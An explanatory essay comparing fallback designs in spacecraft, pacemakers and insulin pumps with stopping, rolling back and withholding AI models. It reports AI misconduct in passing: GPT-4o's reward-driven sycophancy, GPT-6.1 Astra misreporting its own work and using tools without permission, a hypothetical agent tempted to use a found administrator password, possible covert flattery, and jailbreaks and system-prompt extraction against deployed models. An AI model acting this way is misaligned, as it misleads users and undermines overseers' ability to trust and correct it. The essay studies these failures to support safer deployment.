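A spacecraft arriving at Mars must fire its engine at the right moment to slow down, or it will fly past the planet. If it entered safe mode just then, it would stay in good condition but lose its mission. JPL therefore reverses its priorities during critical events such as orbit insertion, so the fault response puts completing the event ahead of keeping the spacecraft safe.

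A fault may interrupt the engine burn, but the burn sequence continues once the fault response has finished. During critical events, engineers may also disable monitors that could raise a false alarm. JPL requires that a false alarm never endanger the spacecraft at other times, but during these events this is only a goal, because even a harmless pause could use up the time available.

*Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes how NEAR, a NASA spacecraft, failed in its first attempt to orbit the asteroid Eros. The engine's normal start-up jolt exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration that engineers had set too low, so the fault protection aborted the burn. The abort script lacked a command, and the spacecraft began to tumble. Its thrusters fired thousands of times, wasting fuel. NEAR got a second chance and reached orbit about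 a year late, but a spacecraft trying to orbit a planet seldom gets one because of the planet's gravity.

Even outside such events, safe mode can be more drastic than the fault requires. In 2023, operators were lowering the orbit of Sentinel-1B, a European radar satellite whose main instrument had lost power. Its thrusters had worn unevenly, and during one burn the imbalance pushed a reaction wheel, used to turn the satellite, above its speed limit. The satellite went into safe mode. Getting it out typically took a full working day, during which it could not manoeuvre to avoid another object.

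*Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) describes the milder response the team then added. The response stops the burn, blocks any further burns in the queue and switches off the thrusters, but leaves the satellite ready to manoeuvre. In the first simulations it acted at a wheel speed of 250 radians per second, well below the 385 that triggers safe mode. Safe mode remained available if the milder response failed. Operators could also switch off the new response before a collision-avoidance burn, because finishing that burn would matter more than protecting the wheel.

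### How often it happens, and how much time it costs

Imken and colleagues at JPL compiled a database of 240 safe-mode events from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which launched in 1989. It lists the cause of each event as environment, hardware, software, operations or unknown. In *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari, Imken and Lightsey used the database to model how often spacecraft enter safe mode and how long they take to recover.

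The unexplained safing events may have more than one kind of cause. In *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari (2018) found that the intervals before them fit two overlapping distributions better than one.

Both studies use the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying when things fail. It gives the probability that an event has happened by time t as

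F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/θ)^β)

The scale, θ, is the time by which about 63% of events have happened. The shape, β, determines how the risk of an event that has not yet happened changes over time. The risk is constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1.

| | Shape β | Scale θ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between entries | 0.867 | 228 days | 245 days |
| Time to recover | 1.144 | 59 hours | 56 hours |

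The chance of an entry within 200 days is therefore 1 − e^(−(200/228)^0.867), or about 59%. Because the shape parameter is below 1, the daily risk falls from about 0.58% ten days after an entry to 0.35% after 400 days.

Engineers fixing the early problems could explain this pattern, but so could differences in reliability between spacecraft, because the more reliable ones would produce most of the long gaps. Pujari and colleagues treat all the entries as coming from one population, so their fit cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

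The shape parameter for recovery is above 1, so a spacecraft's chance of recovering in the next hour rises over time. In the fitted curve, 71.5% of recoveries finish within 72 hours.

An average loss of 56 hours every 245 days is about 1% of a mission. Pujari and colleagues also simulated a six-year Mars mission a million times, assuming that radio contact came only every three days and that restoring normal operations took 12 hours. In 99.7% of the runs, the mission lost no more than 3.7% to 3.9% of its time (82 to 85 days), depending on the statistical model, which is a modest loss for a machine that nobody can visit.

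The averages are better supported than the estimates of rare, long recoveries. Only about 180 entries were usable for the intervals and 120 for the recovery times, and the analysis assumes that one entry never leads to another. Under the fitted curve, about one recovery in 1,500 would take more than two weeks, yet the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter spent over three months in safe mode in 2009. A mixture of two curves fits the recovery times better and places about 5% of them in a cluster around nine days. But Pujari's earlier mixture placed 41% of recoveries in the slower group, so it is still unclear how common long recoveries are.

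Lost time also matters more on missions with electric engines, which are efficient but weak and may have to thrust for months. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) simulated a year-long flight to Venus with the engine always on, and found that two interruptions were more likely than none. Mission designers can plan for this. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) uses the same fits to look for routes that still get the spacecraft to its destination after an interruption.

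### Pacemakers: a few fixed settings

A pacemaker can't stop and wait, because some patients would die without it. Its reduced mode has to keep the patient's heart beating until a doctor can act.

A modern pacemaker adapts to the patient. It may raise the heart rate when a sensor detects movement, time the heart's lower chambers (the ventricles) to follow the upper ones (the atria), and measure how strong a pulse the heart needs. If the pacemaker's computer keeps resetting, none of these functions is reliable. Boston Scientific's pacemakers then switch to a backup called Safety Mode, whose settings nobody can change. It paces the ventricles at 72.5 beats a minute, sending a 5-volt, one-millisecond pulse whenever it detects no natural beat.

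The designers chose settings that need very little information about the patient:

- Pacing only the ventricles is enough to keep blood moving through the body, and it needs only one working lead.
- A fixed rate needs no movement sensor.
- A strong pulse works for almost every patient without any measurement.
- The circuit runs through the pacemaker's metal case, so it needs only one working wire in the lead.

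The backup does still have to detect natural beats, because a pulse at the wrong moment can set off a dangerous rhythm.

The backup pulse drains the battery faster. A pulse's energy is proportional to its voltage squared times its duration, so a backup pulse of 5 volts for 1 millisecond uses (5/2.5)² × (1/0.4) = 10 times as much energy as one at a common setting of 2.5 volts for 0.4 milliseconds. Using the case as part of the circuit also makes the device more likely to register chest-muscle signals as heartbeats and withhold a pulse. The recalls of Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE pacemakers involved this danger.

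Patients may also develop dizziness, breathlessness and fatigue, known together as pacemaker syndrome, because the atria and ventricles no longer beat in sequence. Link and colleagues reported in 2004 that about 18% of the 996 patients with ventricular pacing in the Mode Selection Trial, a US comparison of pacing methods, developed the syndrome. Safety Mode is therefore a poor long-term treatment, but it can keep a patient alive until surgeons can replace the device.

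### Insulin pumps: back to a preset rate

Automated insulin pumps adjust their doses every few minutes, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Their most common problem is that the readings stop or look wrong. Turning the pump off, as the fallback did in Phan and colleagues' simulation, is safe only for a few hours. A commercial pump instead keeps delivering insulin at a steady background (basal) rate and leaves any further dose adjustments to the user.

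Manufacturers choose that rate in different ways. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, released in the US in 2017, recalculated its settings every night from the user's recent insulin needs. If it could not rely on the sensor, it delivered a fixed rate based on that history for up to 90 minutes. If the problem continued, it returned to the rates the user and doctor had programmed. It also left automatic mode if glucose stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 for three hours, since the algorithm was evidently failing to bring it down.

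Tandem's Control-IQ switches to the programmed rates after about 20 minutes without glucose readings. Insulet's Omnipod 5 instead delivers the lower of the programmed rate and the rate it has learned. If it has learned 0.9 units an hour and the programmed rate is 0.7, it delivers 0.7. The learned rate can reduce the dose but never raise it, which limits the harm from bad learning because too much insulin is more immediately dangerous than too little.

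Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 resume automatic dosing on their own when readings return. JPL requires people to restart a cancelled sequence, but it is dealing with a different kind of fault. A pump can easily check that a missing signal has come back, while a spacecraft has no comparable test for an undiagnosed fault.

Published studies usually report the share of time users spend in automatic mode, and the remainder is an upper limit on how long the fallback is active. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) found a median of 90% in automatic mode among 112 people using Control-IQ. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) found about 94% in ordinary use, based on a year of data from some 9,000 users. The remaining time includes sensor changes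 and periods when users chose manual control, so faults account for only part of it.

The 670G did much worse. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 children and young adults. Their time in automatic mode fell from 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth, and 30% stopped using that mode. Young people often find diabetes devices harder to keep up with, so the two pumps' figures are not directly comparable. But the 670G often required a finger-prick test before it would return to automatic mode, so fallbacks often made work for the user. If a reduced mode needs the user's help too often, people may stop using the whole system.

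### Agents that stop and ask

For an AI agent, the equivalent of safe mode is to stop, save its state and ask a person. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around a restriction.

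Suppose an agent copying files lacks permission to read one of the folders, then finds an administrator's password in an old document. Using the password would let it finish the job, but under the draft the agent should report that it could not copy the files. JPL sets similar priorities for spacecraft. Outside critical events, a spacecraft abandons its task to stay safe and in contact.

Unlike the spacecraft, whose priorities are fixed in its software, a model has to learn its priorities. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore sets out what the company wants from its models but provides no evidence that they will comply. It would be safer for software outside the model to enforce the stop, since a model that has gone wrong may also misjudge whether to stop.

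That software would have to do more than end the current conversation. Ding and colleagues' list of stored records implies that an agent may also have unfinished tasks and conditions under which it starts work unprompted. A full stop would also suspend these and withdraw the agent's permission to change anything, but still let it send a report.

An agent that resumes with all of its saved memory may repeat the fault if that memory caused it, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. NASA's approach to restarts suggests keeping the full record for investigators but restarting the agent with less of it, or none if necessary.

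Agents also have critical events. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer accounts to a new database may leave some customers in both databases and others in neither. Hayden and Tumer focus on the last check before a spacecraft takes an irreversible step, when operators can still cancel it. An agent could likewise ask for approval before starting the move, and then either finish it or undo it using a tested procedure.

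### When waiting is a good plan

Shedding functions works if waiting is safe, if somebody will come to help, and if the reduced mode needs little knowledge of the situation.

Waiting is usually safe for a spacecraft between planets or an agent drafting a report, but not for a car in fast traffic or an agent that dispatches ambulances. The designer has to work out how long the reduced mode can last and compare that with how long help takes to arrive. JPL can do this because it has a figure for each, about two weeks for the safe state and a little over two days for an average recovery. Few companies that run AI agents have published either figure.

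Help is also easier to arrange for one spacecraft with its own team than for thousands of agents. Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents, and each stops once a day with a question that takes ten minutes to answer properly. Answering them all would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time staff. With five staff, most agents would wait for days, or the staff would approve requests without reading them. The company would need agents that stop less often, or a milder response for minor problems, like the one on Sentinel-1B.

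The easiest of these conditions to overlook is that a fallback should need little knowledge. Even in safe mode, a spacecraft must determine which way it is pointing and how fast it is turning, and the Japanese telescope Hitomi was lost in 2016 partly because it misjudged its own rotation. A preset insulin rate depends on the patient's needs not having changed much since somebody programmed it. An agent needs almost no judgement to refuse all further changes, but it needs a great deal to decide which half-finished jobs to complete first, and it would be deciding just when people have reason to doubt its judgement.

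## The case for returning to the last version that worked

A company that runs a chatbot can fall back on last month's model. It has no verified controller to use instead, and a chatbot that stops answering is mostly useless. Millions of people have relied on last month's model, and the company has seen many of the problems that arise when they do. The case for rollback is that this record is better evidence of safety than any test the company can run on a new version before release.

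Suppose a chatbot advises someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, since (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905. If the same version then handles a million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. Users also ask about things no tester thought of. After a failed update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that tests will not catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtler problems.

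A version's record in use is imperfect evidence that it works. If it produces ten bad conversations a day and nobody notices, it can still look reliable. The record also covers only situations that have already occurred, unlike a proof about a braking controller, which covers situations the vehicle has never encountered. People have had time to find faults in the version that a rollback restores, but some of those faults may still be there.

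### Keeping the old version available

A developer can restore an old version only if it has kept a snapshot, which is a stored and identified version of a model together with the settings it ran with. Engineers never edit a snapshot, and they save any changed version under a new identifier. A language model's settings include the system prompt, the default amount of reasoning, any separate safety filters, and the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Different teams often release these parts on different schedules, so the developer also needs a record of which versions were running together on a given day.

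A staged rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches. The developer releases the new version to a small share of users, waits, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first group a canary group and the waiting time a soak period.

Suppose a service has ten million users, and an update has a fault that takes two days to notice. Releasing the update to everyone at once exposes all ten million, while releasing it to 1% of them and waiting at least two days before the next stage exposes 100,000. The wait has to be longer than the harm takes to appear, so waiting a few days would not reveal that a chatbot makes people dependent on it over several months.

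Users who still have the old version serve as a comparison group. If complaints rise by a fifth on the day of a release, the cause could be the new version, a news event or the start of the school year. If the developer has assigned users to the two versions at random, as in an A/B test, an outside cause should affect both groups about equally, so a difference between them points to the update. The rarer the harm, the more users the test needs.

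Engineers can make the return fast by running both versions on separate servers, with a router that sends each request to one of them. They move traffic to the new version by changing the router's settings and can move it back the same way within minutes. Sha and colleagues' 1995 method for replacing control software also kept the old unit running until the new one had settled. The drawback is the cost of the second set of servers.

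A rollback takes much longer once the developer has given the old version's servers to the new one. If a service has 2,000 servers and can reload only 100 an hour while still handling its traffic, the rollback will take 20 hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of how it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

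The problem came partly from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

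A small change in the weight of a signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up a fraction w of the total reward, then:

- the honest answer scores 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- the flattering answer scores 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is one third. Training favours honesty below that value and flattery above it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

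The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought each might have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

OpenAI's tests of the combined update mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations showed no cause for concern, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on it.

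OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI then monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. If OpenAI had limited the update to a small group during the two days of monitoring, most users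 would never have received it. But a longer trial would have helped only if somebody had looked beyond the approval ratings.

Users may not have got back exactly the configuration they had before. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt during the update and again after the rollback. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that the first prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the second included one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If both extracts were accurate, the restored system may have combined old weights with a newly written prompt. That combination could well have been an improvement, but it would not already have been in use for months.

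The older weights were also sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and neither of its accounts includes a measurement of how sycophantic the restored version was. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Goldman that fully addressing the problem would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that a model told not to flatter may learn to flatter only when it won't be obvious. The rollback removed the sycophancy the update had added, but it could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

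OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction than to their immediate reactions. Most importantly for later releases, it said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

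OpenAI's 2026 releases show some of these changes in practice. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported new alignment evaluations, including tests of whether the model stays within what a user has authorised. It also used regression tests, which check that a new version resists attacks that worked on earlier ones. Later that month, it cancelled the next version because of the kind of behaviour it had promised to treat as a reason not to launch.

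### Reversals where the weights had not changed

A developer can also make a system worse without changing the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that reduced the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. They came from the software around the models, so restoring earlier weights would not have fixed any of them.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Once a user had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected during the incident.

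The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic introduced it on 25 August and reversed it on 2 September.

The third shows why old code can be worth returning to. In late August, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each word from the model's probabilities. They removed a workaround added the previous December because they thought they had fixed the problem it addressed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault, which could make the system discard the most probable word. Nobody knew that the old code relied on the workaround in this way, and no review of the new code would have revealed it.

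Engineers can roll back a change without diagnosing the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce this last fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Engineers do have to know which change to reverse, which was harder. Complaints had been growing since early August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to a particular change. Each fault affected different users at different rates, which made the reports look random. Anthropic had used canary groups, but its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

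The same difficulty returned in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three more changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users noticed and objected.
- On 26 March, it released code meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made the deletion happen again on every turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made earlier choices.
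- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. A broader set of tests, run after the complaints, found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

With so many parts changing at once, "the last version that worked" may not correspond to any single date. On 5 April, for example, returning to the 20 March configuration would have stopped the forgetting but kept the reduced reasoning. Anthropic has since promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, and a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

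Old settings can do harm if they return at the wrong time. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, updated the software behind Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok soon began praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI explained that the update had brought back instructions it no longer used. Some of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people who are "politically correct". Grok often gave hateful replies to hateful posts.

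xAI noticed the problem the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. This was in effect a partial rollback by accident, with discarded instructions running inside a newer system. xAI's explanation may be incomplete, however. Only days earlier, the company had told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out.

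| Change | Took effect | Response | Time until response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o made sycophantic | 24 April 2025 | Rollback begun 28 April | 4 days |
| Grok given discarded instructions | 7 July 2025 | Bot disabled 8 July | 16 hours |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix deployed from 4 September | 30 days |
| Foreign characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | Rolled back 2 September | 8 days |
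| Claude's word-selection code rewritten | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Rolled back 4 and 12 September | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code's reasoning reduced | 4 March 2026 | Reversed 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code's reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | Fixed 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code's answers shortened | 16 April 2026 | Reversed 20 April | 4 days |

Companies responded fastest when the harm was obvious to anyone who read the output. They usually took weeks to reverse a general loss of quality, and spent most of that time establishing that something was wrong and finding the cause. These are only the cases that companies chose to explain in public, so they may not be typical.

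### Sending single requests to an older model

A full rollback takes the new version away from everyone, including people for whom it works well. If the danger is limited to certain subjects, the developer can instead use a fallback policy, which keeps the new version in place and sends only the risky requests to an older one.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, was good enough at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to be useful to criminals, and Anthropic had similar concerns about biology. It therefore had its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests on these subjects. Opus 4.8 also handled apparent attempts at distillation, in which somebody uses one model's answers to train a competitor. In early data, the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

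Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how the system works for ordinary users:

1. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results.
2. If a classifier flags something, it blocks Fable 5's response.
3. An Opus model receives the same request. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.
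4. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.

Users can turn off the automatic switch, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Companies that build their own products on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request gets no answer from any model.

Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the main reason to trust the older model here is that it knows less. Opus also has a longer record of use, but even if it answered a dangerous question about biology, it could give an attacker less help than Fable 5. This makes an older model a good fallback against misuse. A less capable model could make things worse for a task such as checking a prescription, where the danger is a wrong answer.

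The arrangement also depends on the classifiers, which err in both directions. Anthropic set them to miss fewer dangerous requests, which meant flagging many harmless ones. At launch they blocked almost everything related to biology, so people who asked about their own lab results often got the weaker model. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85% in testing. By then Opus 5 had taken over the biology requests, while Opus 4.8 still received those about hacking.

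At first, Anthropic made some safeguards visible to users, but not those for requests about developing advanced language models. After complaints, it announced that these requests would also fall back openly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb1, reproduces the announcement. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them. But users who don't know that a safeguard has intervened cannot judge how much to trust the answer.

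### Not releasing the new version

Keeping the last version that worked is easier than returning to it after a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the model's faults. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, but it was also less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. In the same report, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described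 a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite signs of a problem and spent about a day removing it. In September 2026, it had tests for the behaviour in question and acted on the results before any customer depended on the model. Users lost the improvements, but nobody had to reverse an agent's unauthorised actions or move millions of conversations between versions.

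This works only for faults that appear in testing, and the argument for experience in use is that many do not. It also depends on the company being willing to accept the loss. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Under commercial pressure, the same company might judge a similar result differently.

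### From limits on some users to full withdrawal

Between leaving a model alone and removing it, a developer has several other options. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set them out in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Borrowing from the way computer security teams handle incidents, they describe responses of increasing severity:

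- **Limits on users.** The developer blocks particular accounts or admits only those it has checked. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, to vetted partners.
- **Limits on frequency.** The developer caps how many requests an account can make, which slows large-scale misuse.
- **Limits on capabilities.** The developer removes a feature, such as access to the web, or filters the model's output.
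- **Limits on uses.** The developer prohibits certain applications, such as medical advice.
- **Shutdown.** The developer withdraws the model from everyone and, in an extreme case, deletes it.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams for this work, and agree with customers in advance that such measures are allowed. They exclude models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

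A developer can choose a milder response only if it has prepared the means to carry it out. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models remained available, so customers could return to an earlier one.

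Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow way around the safeguards should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests.

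A set of US organisations regained approval to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, after 19 days. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The laboratories' safety commitments deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, and much less with how to withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for capabilities such as hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it might cross the highest hacking threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in September to selected organisations first and to paying users in the following days, and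 kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported, on the grounds that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. That argument applies much less to a rollback, because a company that restores last month's version for a week still has a product to sell and can continue its research.

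After Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic proposed an industry scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The rating would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal does not specify when a model should be withdrawn or which version should replace it, and it would not have covered the GPT-4o update, which caused harm without anyone attacking the model.

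## The case for limiting change in advance

A rollback is simpler when less has changed. If a developer makes only small changes of kinds already reviewed, the system stays close to a version known to be safe, and a bad change is easier to find. The FDA uses this idea to let manufacturers update medical devices without a new review each time. Learning theorists have built it into algorithms that depart from an existing policy only as far as the data justify. Both approaches require someone to choose a baseline and decide how far the system may move from it.

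### Authorising changes before they happen

A maker normally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a model that improves with new data, that could mean a new application for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress provided an alternative by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can now authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker can then make any change consistent with the plan without applying again. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, explains that plans are optional and that section 515C covers every type of device, not only AI.

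The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, which the agency issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes. For each, it states how often it expects to make the change, whether software or people will make it, and whether it will apply to every device or only to certain hospitals or patients.
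- **Modification protocol.** This describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker has to fix the criteria for passing the tests in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Combinations matter because changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI suspected of its GPT-4o update.

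An authorised plan binds the maker, although the guidance does not. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it. Every change must also keep the device within its intended use, and changing the plan usually requires a new application. If an update fails its tests and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. The device stays on its existing version, so no rollback is needed.

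Each plan also has a title and a version number, which the FDA cites in its letter of authorisation. If the device carries an identifier, each new version needs a new one, and the labelling has to describe the version in use. When the maker next applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the changes it has already made under the plan, which the FDA does not intend to review again. These records help a hospital work out which version it was running when something went wrong, but they do not guarantee that the maker can still reinstall an older one.

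### A plan for a patient monitor

One invented example in the FDA's guidance is intensive care software that analyses signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must have a significantly lower false alarm rate, and its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must stay within a stated margin of the original device's.

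The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The maker has to show that the retrained model detects at least 87%. If it detects 178 of 200 test episodes, or 89%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range is about 85.4%, so the update fails. If it detects 890 of 1,000, also 89%, the lower end is about 87.4% and the update passes, because chance has less effect on the result of a larger test.

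Comparing each version with the original stops small losses from adding up. If a new version only had to come within three percentage points of the one before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The FDA therefore asks makers to test against both the original and the most recent version.

The baseline can still move in the long run. Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. But once the FDA has cleared a later application that includes those changes, makers can compare new devices with the changed version.

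Two of the FDA's other scenarios show where a plan stops applying. In one, the monitor's maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. Adding this claim to the labelling requires a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In the other, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a group of patients named in its plan, but it cannot follow the planned method for deciding what counts as a correct answer and uses a different one. The maker has to apply again because the plan doesn't include the new method, even though it includes the change to the software.

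### Monitoring and rollback in the plan

A plan also has to cover what happens after release. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), two lawyers' summary of the August 2025 guidance, lists real-world monitoring and rollback criteria among the procedures a plan should describe. Monitoring should look for adverse events, drift, and changes in performance for particular groups of patients. The maker should also state its triggers, how often it will monitor, and its plans for rollback.

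The December 2024 text gives makers little help with rollback. The last in a long series of questions for makers to consider is whether there will be criteria or a plan for resetting devices to a previous version, "if applicable". The text is more specific about retraining, which it suggests doing when enough new data have arrived, when somebody observes drift, or at regular intervals. It gives no similar examples of when to roll back.

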